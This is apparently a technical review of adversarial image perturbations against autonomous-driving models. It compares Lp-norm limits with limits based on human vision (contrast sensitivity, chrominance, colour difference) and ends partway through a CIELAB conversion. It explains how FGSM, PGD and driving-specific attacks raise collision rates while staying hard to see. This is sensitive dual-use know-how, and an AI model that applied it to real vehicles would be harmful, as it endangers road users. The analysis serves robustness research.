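# Hiding adversarial changes in driving images: colour, chrominance and frequency-band limits compared with norm limits

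## Adversarial changes to driving images, and what the eye can see

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. It is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, trace the discovery to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog in a way people could not see, and the neural network AlexNet labelled the result an ostrich. Researchers have since found the same weakness in models that detect objects, track them between frames, or divide a scene into road, pavement and sky.

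Most attackers keep the change small by limiting its Lp norm, a measure of size computed from pixel values alone. Others base their methods on human vision. They limit the perceived colour difference, move the change into the colour part of the signal, recolour objects plausibly, or confine the change to patterns too fine for people to see well. Judging whether these methods hide anything requires knowing both how the attacks work and what people can see, two subjects that are rarely covered together.

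OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma.ai, uses a network called Supercombo to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered only the part of each frame that showed that vehicle and compared the network's estimate with its estimate for the clean frame. When the vehicle was within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, while a calculated adversarial perturbation changed it by 34.45 metres. At 60 to 80 metres, the changes were 0.14 and 8.49 metres. Chen and colleagues think the attack works better at close range because a near vehicle fills more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to alter.

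### The attack as an optimisation

Call the image x, the correct output y, the model f and the perturbation δ. The attacker looks for the δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct one. D measures how far the altered image is from the original, and ε is the budget, the largest distance allowed. In most published attacks, D is an Lp norm of δ, and a common limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attacks based on human vision also try to increase L, but they replace the Lp norm with a different measure of change.

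Akhtar and colleagues also give a broader version, which drops the norm and requires only that people perceive the altered image as clean, which is the attacker's actual goal. Nobody has a formula for which images people perceive as clean, so limits on the norm, colour difference and frequency are all approximations, and the interesting question is how good each one is.

A driving model outputs a path. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) represents this path as a series of future positions on the ground, called waypoints, and defines the attacker's goal as shifting them by more than a chosen distance. An attack can therefore succeed by bending the path half a lane to the left, without causing any wrong label.

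The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, makes a one-step attempt at the problem:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss of a model with parameters θ. The sign of its gradient with respect to the image shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker uses only this sign, not the gradient's size, and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The effects of these small changes add up, whereas those of random noise largely cancel.

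Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge, which is the projection. The gradient is reliable only near the current image, so many corrected steps usually raise the loss more than a single long one. Auto-PGD, which also adapts the step size as it runs, produced the 34.45 metres reported above, compared with 18.34 metres for FGSM in the same test. In adversarial training, a standard defence, the developer uses the same method to search for the worst perturbation within the budget, then trains the model to give the correct output for the perturbed image.

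The ranking of the attacks is less stable than it looks from these numbers, so an attack's name is a poor guide to its strength in a particular experiment. Chen and colleagues also attacked a stop-sign detector and scored it by mean average precision, where 100 per cent is perfect. The detector scored 70.49 per cent under random noise, 72.65 under FGSM and 95.09 under Auto-PGD, so the supposedly strongest attack did the least harm. A better optimiser with the same budget and loss should not leave the score about 25 points higher than random noise does. Perhaps the noise and the attacks differed in size, or Auto-PGD was raising a loss that had little to do with finding signs.

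Neither FGSM nor PGD has a term for what a person sees, and both allow the same maximum change in a hedge as in a clear sky. Zeng and colleagues ran both alongside three newer attacks and found that the methods they used for comparison often left visible high-frequency patterns or patches of distorted colour.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers test

Computing a gradient requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including the parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs, and usually either queries the model or computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers to the real one. The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), for example, uses queries. It picks a random direction, either a single pixel or a single frequency pattern, adds or subtracts a small step along it, keeps whichever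 version lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, and repeats with another direction. Querying takes too long for an attack on a moving car, and a transferred perturbation is often less effective on the real model than on the substitute.

Grey-box attacks lie between these, but the term is loose. Akhtar and colleagues instead call them white-box attacks with restricted knowledge, since an attacker with partial knowledge may be able to learn more. Zeng and colleagues, for example, say their attack requires knowing only that the target contains a Transformer, a type of network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. Their formal threat model, however, gives the attacker the gradients of that Transformer, and anyone who can compute those effectively has a large part of the system. The claim that less knowledge is enough rests on their separate tests of whether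 the attack transfers between models.

Most published attacks also assume the attacker can directly edit the image that reaches the model. Akhtar and colleagues call these digital attacks, as opposed to physical ones, which change objects in front of the camera.

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they run the model on recorded frames, with and without the perturbation, and compare the predicted paths. Zeng and colleagues average the distance between corresponding waypoints, and they count an attack as successful if it leads to a collision, a departure from the road or a lane deviation beyond a set threshold. Because no car moves in an open-loop test, these events can only be inferred from the predicted path. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, and each action changes what the camera shows next. Small errors can then build up over several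 seconds, or the model can correct itself before anything happens. Researchers measure how much of the route the car completed and how often it left the road, hit something, got stuck or ran out of time. The two kinds of test can disagree about the same attack, and the closed-loop result is more relevant to safety.

### The images and the driving agents

Studies in this area often use two public collections of photographs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains more than 50,000 cropped pictures of road signs in 43 classes, many of them only a few dozen pixels wide. nuScenes contains 1,000 street scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with images from six cameras around the car. The sign fills nearly all of a GTSRB picture, while a nuScenes frame has large areas of sky and asphalt next to trees, façades and traffic, and this mixture affects what an observer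 notices.

TransFuser and SimLingo are driving agents, models that turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. TransFuser combines a camera image with a bird's-eye view from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Each input has its own encoder, and Transformer modules exchange information between the two at several stages. TransFuser's training set comes from CARLA, an open driving simulator, where a rule-based expert with privileged information about the simulated world produced 228,000 frames at two per second. Zeng and colleagues divide the frames into complex scenes, with dense traffic at junctions without signals, and common scenes, with ordinary highway driving.

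SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, in which a language model turns camera images into driving decisions. A vision Transformer cuts each image into tiles, adds a small thumbnail of the whole frame, and converts everything into tokens that the language model, Qwen2, can process. SimLingo's data also come from CARLA and comprise 3.1 million frames at four per second. Zeng and colleagues sort their samples into day and night. TransFuser uses LiDAR as well as a camera, so an attacker who alters only the camera image leaves its other input intact. Both agents learned from rendered scenes, so results on them apply more directly to computer graphics than to photographs.

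### The threshold of seeing

Vision scientists describe the limit of perception with the just noticeable difference (JND). Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, define it as the smallest change in a signal that a human observer perceives, or equivalently the largest distortion that remains imperceptible under a given viewing condition. A classical approximation, the generalised form of Weber's law, is

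JND(X) = kX + ΔXₛ

where X is the strength of the signal, k a constant fraction for the type of stimulus, and ΔXₛ a small term that matters only when the signal is weak. The threshold grows with the signal. A step in luminance (the light-dark part of an image) that an observer sees on dark tarmac may be invisible on a sunlit wall.

Keeping a change just below a published detection threshold does not guarantee that it is imperceptible. In *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) showed observers a faint striped patch in one of four quadrants of a screen and asked which quadrant held it. Guessing gives 25 per cent correct answers, and they set the threshold at 81 per cent, so people still find a patch somewhat fainter than the threshold more often than chance allows. An altered image is indistinguishable from the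 original only if an observer who compares the two does no better than chance.

A weaker standard requires only that a change be inconspicuous, meaning that people can see it but someone without the original finds nothing suspicious. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* notes that many detection experiments let observers compare intervals with and without the target, whereas in natural conditions they typically cannot compare the exact same image in both states. Experiments that allow direct comparison therefore test the stricter standard and provide little evidence about the weaker one.

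### Contrast sensitivity

A pattern's visibility depends heavily on how fine it is. Vision scientists measure fineness as spatial frequency, in cycles per degree of visual angle, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe together. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) gives, for each spatial frequency, the reciprocal of the lowest contrast at which an observer detects the pattern, so a sensitivity of 50 means a threshold contrast of 2 per cent. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 data sets into a single model that accounts for spatial frequency, flicker rate, colour, background brightness, pattern size and distance from the point of gaze. Visibility also depends on the observer's age and viewing distance.

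For luminance the curve rises and then falls. Some twenty observers took part in the main experiment of Wuerger and colleagues, who used patches from 0.5 to 6 cycles per degree and backgrounds from near darkness to 7,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m²), the brightness of a sunlit outdoor surface. At medium and high light levels sensitivity peaked between 1 and 2 cycles per degree, where people could reliably detect contrasts of 2 to 3 per cent. They fitted the results with a curve of this form:

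log₁₀ S = log₁₀ P − ((log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f₀) / w)²

S is the sensitivity at frequency f, P is the peak sensitivity, f₀ is the frequency of the peak, and w is a width. At 200 cd/m², P is about 51, f₀ is about 1.6 cycles per degree, and w is about 0.96.

Textbook curves usually put the peak higher, and the design of the experiment accounts for much of the difference. Each patch contained the same small number of stripes, so the patches shrank as the stripes got finer, from 4 degrees across at 0.5 cycles per degree to a third of a degree at 6. Larger patterns are easier to see, and in a further experiment Wuerger and colleagues found that the threshold falls as the area grows, with a slope between −0.29 and −0.47 on logarithmic axes. Applying those slopes to the fitted curve moves the peak for patterns of constant size to roughly 3 or 4 cycles per degree. The correction is rough, but it matters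 here because an adversarial perturbation usually covers the whole frame.

Chrominance is the part of the signal that carries colour once light-dark is removed. As patterns get finer, the eye loses sensitivity to it sooner than to luminance. Wuerger and colleagues measured two colour directions, red-green and yellow-violet. For both, sensitivity was highest at 0.5 cycles per degree, the lowest frequency in the main experiment, and did not clearly fall when they tested down to 0.125. On the fitted curves for 200 cd/m², red-green sensitivity at 4 cycles per degree is about a sixth of its peak, while luminance sensitivity is still about two thirds of its peak. Fine colour grain is therefore hard to see, even though broad washes of colour are easy to see, and attackers exploit this when they hide a perturbation in chrominance.

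Two complications prevent a simple rule. First, people are more sensitive to red-green than to light-dark at low frequencies when contrast is measured in the study's units, which count changes in the response of the eye's colour receptors. This comparison depends partly on how one defines contrast, since an ordinary screen can produce only small red-green contrasts in those units. Second, a pattern meant to vary only in colour nearly always varies a little in brightness for a particular observer, who may be detecting that brightness variation at high frequencies. Wuerger and colleagues had to include this variation in their model to explain the results at 4 cycles per degree and above. *Chromatic spatial contrast sensitivity estimated by visual evoked cortical potential and psychophysics* reports colour curves that agree with older ones up to 2 or 3 cycles per degree and are higher beyond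 that, possibly for the same reason.

At full contrast, people can see surprisingly fine red-green detail. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, slid a monitor towards and away from 18 observers to find the resolution at which stripes one pixel wide disappeared. The limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. They did not adjust the colours to each observer, so the red-green stripes may also have differed slightly in brightness, which would have made them easier to see. This hardly matters for an attacker, because colours on a screen produce the same brightness differences, and a person can notice a perturbation through its brightness as well as its colour.

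All these limits apply at the point of gaze. In the same experiment, the resolution limit ten degrees away from that point was 2.3 times lower for black and white and nearly five times lower for both colour directions. A viewer who does not know where to look is therefore much worse at detecting changes than one who does.

### Light level and texture

The eye adjusts to the prevailing light (luminance adaptation), but only partly at the extremes. In the fits by Wuerger and colleagues, peak luminance sensitivity is about 8 against a background of 0.02 cd/m², 51 at 200 cd/m² and 26 at 7,000 cd/m². They suspected that the dark room around the display caused the drop at the bright end, but repeating the measurement with strong lamps beside the screen made no systematic difference. Colour sensitivity showed no comparable drop. A dim screen therefore hides perturbations that a well-lit one reveals,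 and the eye is less sensitive across large regions of a night scene.

The experiment in *Effects of Mean Luminance Changes on Human Contrast Perception* suddenly raised the brightness of a whole screen sevenfold, from 14 to 98 cd/m², just as a striped pattern appeared. The pattern always looked fainter than it was. For three observers, and for contrasts above 0.1 or 0.2, the loss in apparent contrast was a nearly fixed amount between 0.03 and 0.08, so faint patterns lost a larger share of their contrast than strong ones. Switching from a dark frame to a bright one is therefore a poor way to look for a perturbation.

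CSF measurements use a uniform background, but in real images the patterns behind a change can hide it, an effect called contrast masking. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, include it among the basic facts that any model of early human vision should reproduce. They distinguish masking that depends on the background's energy from masking that depends on how closely the background resembles the pattern in frequency or orientation. In a driving image, leaves, gravel and brickwork can conceal a fine perturbation that would be visible against clear sky or smooth asphalt. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf and colleagues point out that masking follows different rules at different frequencies and light levels, but that dividing each contrast by its CSF threshold largely removes these differences.

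Texture does not reliably hide changes, however. In the experiments reported in *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, observers searched for targets blended into natural images. They were best at finding the targets that most resembled their surroundings, the opposite of what masking by similarity predicts. The reason is that when the target's light stripes fall on light parts of the background, local contrast rises and the target stands out. The experimenters could make a target easy to see or impossible to detect just by shifting its stripes relative to the background. A rule that allows more change wherever an image is busy does not account for this alignment.

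### One frame at two sizes

If a frame 1,920 pixels wide fills a monitor 60 cm wide, each pixel is 60 / 1,920 = 0.03125 cm across. For a viewer whose eyes are 60 cm from the screen, one degree of visual angle near the middle of the screen covers 60 × tan 1° ≈ 1.047 cm, or 1.047 / 0.03125 ≈ 33.5 pixels. The finest pattern the screen can show alternates single light and dark pixels, so each cycle takes two pixels and the limit is about 17 cycles per degree.

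This is well within what the eye can resolve. At 94 pixels per degree, an average observer would have to move back to about 1.7 metres before black and white stripes one pixel wide disappeared. If a perturbation that fine is invisible from 60 cm, it is because its contrast is low.

If the viewer enlarges the frame fourfold to inspect a detail, the same stripes come to about 4.2 cycles per degree. That is past the peak that Wuerger and colleagues measured with their shrinking patches, and close to the peak for patterns of constant size. For a small patch of stripes, their curve at 200 cd/m² gives a sensitivity of about 4 before the enlargement and 33 after it, so the threshold contrast falls from 25 per cent to 3 per cent. The sensitivity of 4 is an extrapolation, since they tested nothing finer than 6 cycles per degree in that experiment, but the direction of the change is not in doubt.

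If the stripes alternate between 8 levels above and 8 levels below mid-grey, their contrast on a standard screen is about 13 per cent. By these estimates, a small patch of them on a plain background would probably go unnoticed at normal size but stand out clearly when enlarged, even though the pixel values are unchanged. Stripes that filled the frame would be easier to see at either size, so the example does not show that a change of 8 levels always goes unnoticed at normal size.

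Whether a perturbation is visible therefore depends on both the image and the viewing conditions. A claim that it is imperceptible is incomplete without the screen, viewing distance and magnification. For example, a GTSRB traffic sign image 32 pixels wide covers less than one degree of visual angle on this monitor, which is too small to study comfortably, so people who judge such images by eye will usually be looking at an enlargement.

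## Why a small norm does not mean an invisible change

An Lp norm turns a whole perturbation into one number. If the perturbation δ has d values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, then for any p of 1 or more

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Attackers use four versions, and a limit on each permits something different:

- L0 counts the values that differ at all, and does not fit the formula. Under an L0 limit, an attacker can change only a few values, but can take them from black to white.
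- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes. The attacker can spend the total on a few large changes or on many small ones.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance. Because it squares each change, one change of 200 levels costs as much as 625 changes of 8 levels.
- L∞ is the largest single change. An L∞ limit of 8 levels lets the attacker change every value in the frame, as long as none moves by more than 8.

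*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) lists the leading attack at the time for each of three norms: an iterative version of FGSM for L∞, Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2, and the elastic-net attack for L1.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that Goodfellow and colleagues originally chose L∞ because digital devices round small changes away, a reason based more on devices than on human vision. This justifies a limit of a fraction of one level, since an image with 256 levels per value cannot store smaller changes, but not a limit of 8 levels. The paper also objects to L∞ because people respond to the number of pixels changed as well as to the largest change, though it considers the choice of norm unimportant in practice.

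### The two premises

Anyone who uses a norm limit as a stand-in for human vision relies on at least one of two premises:

- Sufficiency: if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the altered image looks like the original.
- Necessity: if the altered image looks like the original, then ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) concludes that a small Lp-norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for a change to be imperceptible. Attackers assume it is sufficient when they call a perturbation imperceptible because it stays within 8/255. A developer who trains a model against every perturbation within 8/255, and then considers it safe from hidden changes, assumes that any larger change would be noticed.

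Whether a small norm is enough to keep an image looking the same also matters to the developer. If some images within the norm limit look like something else to people, adversarial training still teaches the model to give them the original label.

### Small norms that people notice

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm is sufficient for two images to look alike. They ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, with 399 participants in all. They did not ask people to rate similarity, because two images can be similar in many ways. Instead, each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw the originals, another saw ordinary adversarial images made to fool only a neural network, and the last saw images with a similar or identical norm that were designed to mislead people too. If the groups disagree about what an image shows, the versions must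 look different.

For L0, they used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. A team member edited the digits in a photo editor, changing 4.48 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 35 per digit. The ordinary attack changed slightly more, 4.90 per cent. For L2 and L∞, they used colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, and generated both kinds of adversarial image automatically. SSIM (structural similarity) compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. At the same norm, they steered the ordinary images towards a high SSIM with the original and the misleading ones towards a low SSIM.

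| Norm of the change | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, ordinary adversarial images | Correct labels, images designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

(Pixel values run from 0 to 1.)

Under the L0 norm, changing 35 pixels is enough to redraw part of a digit, and participants who answered wrongly were nearly as confident as others who answered correctly.

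The results for photographs are weaker evidence about current practice because the limits were high. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, more than three times the common 8, and an L2 norm of 6 spread evenly over such a photograph is about 28 levels per value. At L∞ 0.1, even the ordinary adversarial images lowered accuracy from 91 to 79 per cent. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might guarantee similarity, but warn that attackers might then find no successful perturbations. They also stress that their results do not show that earlier published attacks were visible.

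In another respect the test was lenient, because a participant who saw a very grainy picture and still answered "dog" counted as correct. People can notice changes that are much too small to alter their answers. The studies show that norm limits can fail badly, but not how low a limit must be to keep changes invisible.

A full-size driving frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6,220,800 colour values, three per pixel. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of 8 × √6,220,800, or about 19,950. Changing only a square of s by s pixels by 200 levels gives a norm of 200 × √(3s²), which reaches the same figure when s is about 58. An L2 limit that allows the first change therefore also allows the second. With random signs, the first change is faint grain, but the second could turn a patch of dark asphalt almost white, and the patch would be nearly 2 cm across on a monitor 60 cm wide.

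The other norms give the two changes different sizes, but which one is larger depends on the norm. The block is 25 times larger by L∞, while the grain is 25 times larger by L1 and more than 600 times larger by L0.

No Lp norm depends on how the changes are arranged, either. An attacker can move them around the frame or flip their signs without altering the L0, L1, L2 or L∞ norm. For example, apart from any clipping at black or white, the norms are the same for any change that shifts every value by 8 levels, whether up or down. Adding 8 levels everywhere brightens the picture slightly, which few people would notice without the original. Random signs produce grain. Alternating the signs in stripes ten pixels wide produces a pattern with about 1.7 cycles per degree for a viewer 60 cm from that monitor, close to the eye's peak sensitivity. On a mid-grey background, the pattern's contrast is more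 than six times the threshold that Wuerger and colleagues measured at that frequency.

### Why the grain shows on sky and road

A patch of sky may have a tiny gradient because it has little effect on where the model steers. FGSM and PGD discard the size of the gradient, so the sky can change by up to 8 levels, just like the car ahead. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* instead uses a step along the gradient itself, which suits an L2 limit and leaves regions with a small gradient almost unchanged.

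Clear sky and smooth asphalt also have little texture to mask the grain. Neighbouring pixels there may differ by only a level or two, so grain of 8 levels is the strongest pattern in the area. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* with a photograph of a room. They changed ten pixels by the same amount, first on a cluttered desk and then on a plain black bag. The changes are hard to find on the desk but easy to see on the bag.

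Luo and colleagues proposed a distance that takes this into account:

D = Σ δᵢ / SD(xᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the size of the change to pixel i, and SD(xᵢ) is the standard deviation of the pixel values around it, for example in a three-by-three square. If the standard deviation is 2 levels in the sky and 40 in a hedge, a change of 8 levels adds 4 to the distance in the sky and 0.2 in the hedge. An attacker who must keep D below a limit will therefore put most of the perturbation in the hedge.

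The formula is crude because it is undefined where the surroundings are perfectly uniform, as in an overexposed sky, and it ignores how the changes line up with the texture behind them. Luo and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, not on driving images. Even so, it addresses a fault in sign-based attacks, which make much of their visible change where it helps the attack least.

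### Large norms that nobody notices

If an attacker shifts the whole frame one pixel to the right, each pixel takes on the colour of its left neighbour, and the perturbation is the difference between the two. This difference is close to zero in clear sky, but at the edge of a lane marking, where a value of 220 meets asphalt at 60, it is 160 levels, twenty times the common L∞ limit. The L2 norm exceeds that of the 8-level grain whenever the root-mean-square difference between neighbouring values is more than 8 levels, which is plausible in a frame full of trees, façades and traffic.

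People do not notice the shift. It covers about a thirtieth of a degree for a viewer 60 cm from the monitor, and a camera on a moving car jolts the picture by more than that from frame to frame. Someone flicking between the two versions on one screen would probably see the picture jump, so the shift is inconspicuous but not strictly indistinguishable. That distinction hardly matters on the road, where nobody has the original to compare.

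Small shifts and rotations can also fool networks. Sharif and colleagues calculated norms for two published examples of 32 by 32 pixels, in which such a change made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both images, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest change was at least 87 per cent of the full scale, and the L2 norm was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43. Training the network against every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 6 would have covered neither example. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) likewise notes that models hardened against L∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations, and argues that no single, simply defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough.

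Choosing a better ε cannot solve the problem, because norms can rank images in the wrong order. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that, by L0, L1 and L2, a handwritten digit can be closer to an image of a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. In one example, a 7 and a 9 are 3.21 apart in L2. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.2 on the same scale gives an L2 norm of 5.6, yet the digit stays readable. A limit high enough to allow the noisy copy therefore also allows the wrong digit. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

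SSIM has the same weakness. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its transformed copy, but 0.89 between photographs of two different animals. Replacing the norm with a measure based on human vision therefore doesn't necessarily help.

### The case for norms

Norms are easy to implement and study mathematically, as Goodfellow points out. Projecting a perturbation back inside an L∞ limit means clipping each value, and for an L2 limit it means shrinking the whole perturbation by one factor. Neither step requires a model of the eye, a screen or a viewing distance. Norms are also defined more precisely than most measures of visibility. Two research groups that report results at 8/255 have allowed the same set of perturbations, which makes their attacks and defences easier to compare.

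Norms also let developers prove that a classifier will resist certain changes. Suppose the classifier's chosen answer leads the next best by a margin m, and a developer can prove that a perturbation changes this lead by at most K for each unit of its L2 norm. Then no perturbation with a norm below m/K can change the answer. For deep networks, the K that developers can prove is often so large that the guarantee covers only very small changes, but it covers all of them, including those that no attacker has thought of. To prove the same for every image that looks unchanged, developers would first have to define that set.

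A low enough norm limit does guarantee invisibility. Changes of less than half a level disappear when software rounds the image to whole levels. Above that, visibility depends on the pattern. Stripes that alternate between 2 levels above and 2 levels below mid-grey have a contrast of about 3.4 per cent, and Wuerger and colleagues put the threshold for stripes of the most visible width at about 2 per cent. With 1 level either way, the contrast is 1.7 per cent, just below the threshold for small patches, but large patterns are easier to see. A limit that hides every possible pattern is therefore probably about one level or less. Attack noise is often finer than these stripes, so a looser limit may hide it, but only a test with viewers can establish that.

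This defence rescues sufficiency at the expense of necessity. The lower the limit, the more invisible changes fall outside it.

### Norm limits in two driving studies

Driving researchers still rely on norm limits. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack first published in a journal in 2024. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every frame, but UniAda finds one that works on nearly all the frames of a video. It also targets two outputs at once, pushing the steering to the right and increasing acceleration. During the search, the method keeps adjusting the weight of each goal so that neither dominates.

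In white-box, open-loop tests, Zhang and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 2 levels for seven simulated videos and 5 levels for seven real ones. On the simulated videos, the perturbation changed the steering of two models by 29.2 and 25.6 degrees on average, and their acceleration output, converted to speed, by 22.3 and 19.6 km/h. FGSM at the same limit changed the steering by about 1 degree. On the real videos, the perturbation changed a third model's steering by 3.54 degrees and its speed by 11.0 km/h, despite the looser limit. That model also uses optical flow, a measure of motion between frames, which the attack did not alter, so the weaker result may have little to do with the footage being real.

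The limits were chosen as a compromise between causing errors and keeping the image similar, and the choice is supported with sample images at several limits. Still images are poor evidence here because the same grain sits on every frame while the scene moves behind it. A viewer of the video might notice the grain as they would notice dirt on a windscreen.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. A small change in the scores can make such a planner choose a dangerous path instead of a safe one. The attack uses PGD to change only the front camera image, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Its loss rewards driving forward regardless of traffic, drifting sideways and braking abruptly. Bouzidi and colleagues tested the attack on four planners using NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores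 planned paths in recorded scenes where other road users do not react. They compared it with ordinary PGD, which raises the planner's own training loss within the same limit.

| Planner | Collision rate, clean images | Collision rate, ordinary PGD | Collision rate, *Off the Rails* attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 9.14% | 38.42% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 29.80% | 50.65% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 30.72% | 45.04% |
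| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 8.01% | 25.82% |

The two attacks have the same norm limit, so the norm does not indicate how much harm a perturbation does. The choice of loss accounts for most of the difference between them. The collision rates are also more informative than the 100 per cent attack success rate that Bouzidi and colleagues report for every planner. They count a rival attack on DiffusionDrive as succeeding 44 per cent of the time, even though the planner's overall driving score was slightly higher than on clean images. Their conclusion gives collision rates of up to 60.4 per cent, but in their results that figure is the share of scenes in which GTRS-DP left the road.

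The most useful result on visibility comes from testing GTRS-Aug at different limits. The collision rate was 11.39 per cent for clean images, apparently in the same scenes, and rose to 30.38 per cent at 2/255, 50.63 per cent at 8/255 and 54.43 per cent at both 16/255 and 32/255. A quarter of the usual 8/255 limit produced about half of the increase in collisions seen at 8/255. Attacks still worked under strict limits here and with UniAda at 2 levels, although Sharif and colleagues worried that such limits might leave attackers with nothing that works. The models in both cases had no special defence.

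*Off the Rails* supports its claim that the changes are imperceptible mainly with example frames, in which the altered images look nearly identical to the clean ones. The changes may well be imperceptible at the size of a printed figure, but the examples do not establish whether a person would notice them on a full-size screen.

### Spreading out an L1 budget

L1 limits raise a different question, because L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes in a few conspicuous spots. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks need those spots in order to work. They kept the L1 budget B and added a cap c on each individual change:

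‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the total change allowed, B, is set to 20, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a cap on the change to each value, an attacker could use all of B by raising just 20 values from black to full brightness. With a cap of 4/255, the attacker would have to change at least 1,275 values to use the same total.

One study tested three L1 attacks on image classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, model and data set. In every combination, it was possible to cap the change to any pixel value and still keep at least 95 per cent of the attack's original success rate. The tightest caps that did so ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. At those caps the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their original success rate, while the largest change typically fell by 80 per cent. For example, the L1 version of Auto-PGD fooled a common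 ImageNet classifier 89.03 per cent of the time without a cap and 84.99 per cent with a cap of 4/255.

Shirian and colleagues measured how widely the attack spread its changes by dividing the square of the L1 norm by the square of the L2 norm. The result is N for N changes of equal size, so it would be about 6.2 million for the grain in the earlier example and about 10,000 for the block. In their experiments this number nearly tripled at the median. But the cap has to apply during the search, because clipping a finished perturbation removes some of the change without letting the attack make up for it elsewhere. Clipping lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than searching under the cap did.

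The large, visible changes were therefore mostly unnecessary for fooling standard classifiers. Results varied more for models with adversarial training, and no single cap suited every attack. In some ImageNet tests, the capped images were also closer to the originals by LPIPS and DISTS, two distances computed from neural network features. None of the models was a driving model, and Shirian and colleagues do not claim that the changes were invisible to people.

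Adding a cap on how much each pixel can change brings an L1 limit closer to being sufficient for an invisible change, because the cap excludes the bright spots that L1 alone allows. But as Sharif and colleagues point out, if no single test is necessary for a change to be invisible, passing several of them at once isn't necessary either. Shifting an image by one pixel fails both the L1 limit and the cap, yet people do not notice the shift.

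## Limiting the perceived colour difference

An Lp norm gives equal weight to a one-level change in red, green or blue. People do not perceive these changes equally, so one perturbation can be much easier to see than another of equal norm. Some attackers therefore replace the norm with a colour difference (Delta E), a distance between two colours designed to match the difference people perceive.

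### From RGB values to CIELAB

The light a screen emits is not proportional to the RGB values it receives. On a standard screen, raising a channel from 128 to 140 increases its light by about a fifth, while raising it from 28 to 40 increases it by about four fifths. The channels also contribute unequally to brightness. Green supplies 72 per cent of the luminance of white, red 21 per cent and blue 7 per cent.

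The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published the CIELAB colour space in 1976, aiming to make equal distances in it correspond to equal perceived colour differences. Converting RGB to CIELAB takes four steps.

1. Scale each value c to between 0 and 1 and undo the screen's coding. For all but the darkest values, the linear value is ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.
2. Mix the linear values R, G and B into three new quantities, of which Y is the luminance:
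   X = 0.4124R + 0.3576G + 0.1805B
   Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B
   Z = 0.0193R + 0.1192G + 0.9505B
3. Divide each by its value for white (Xₙ, Yₙ, Zₙ) and apply a function f, which is the cube root except very close to black, where it is a straight line.
4. Compute the three coordinates:
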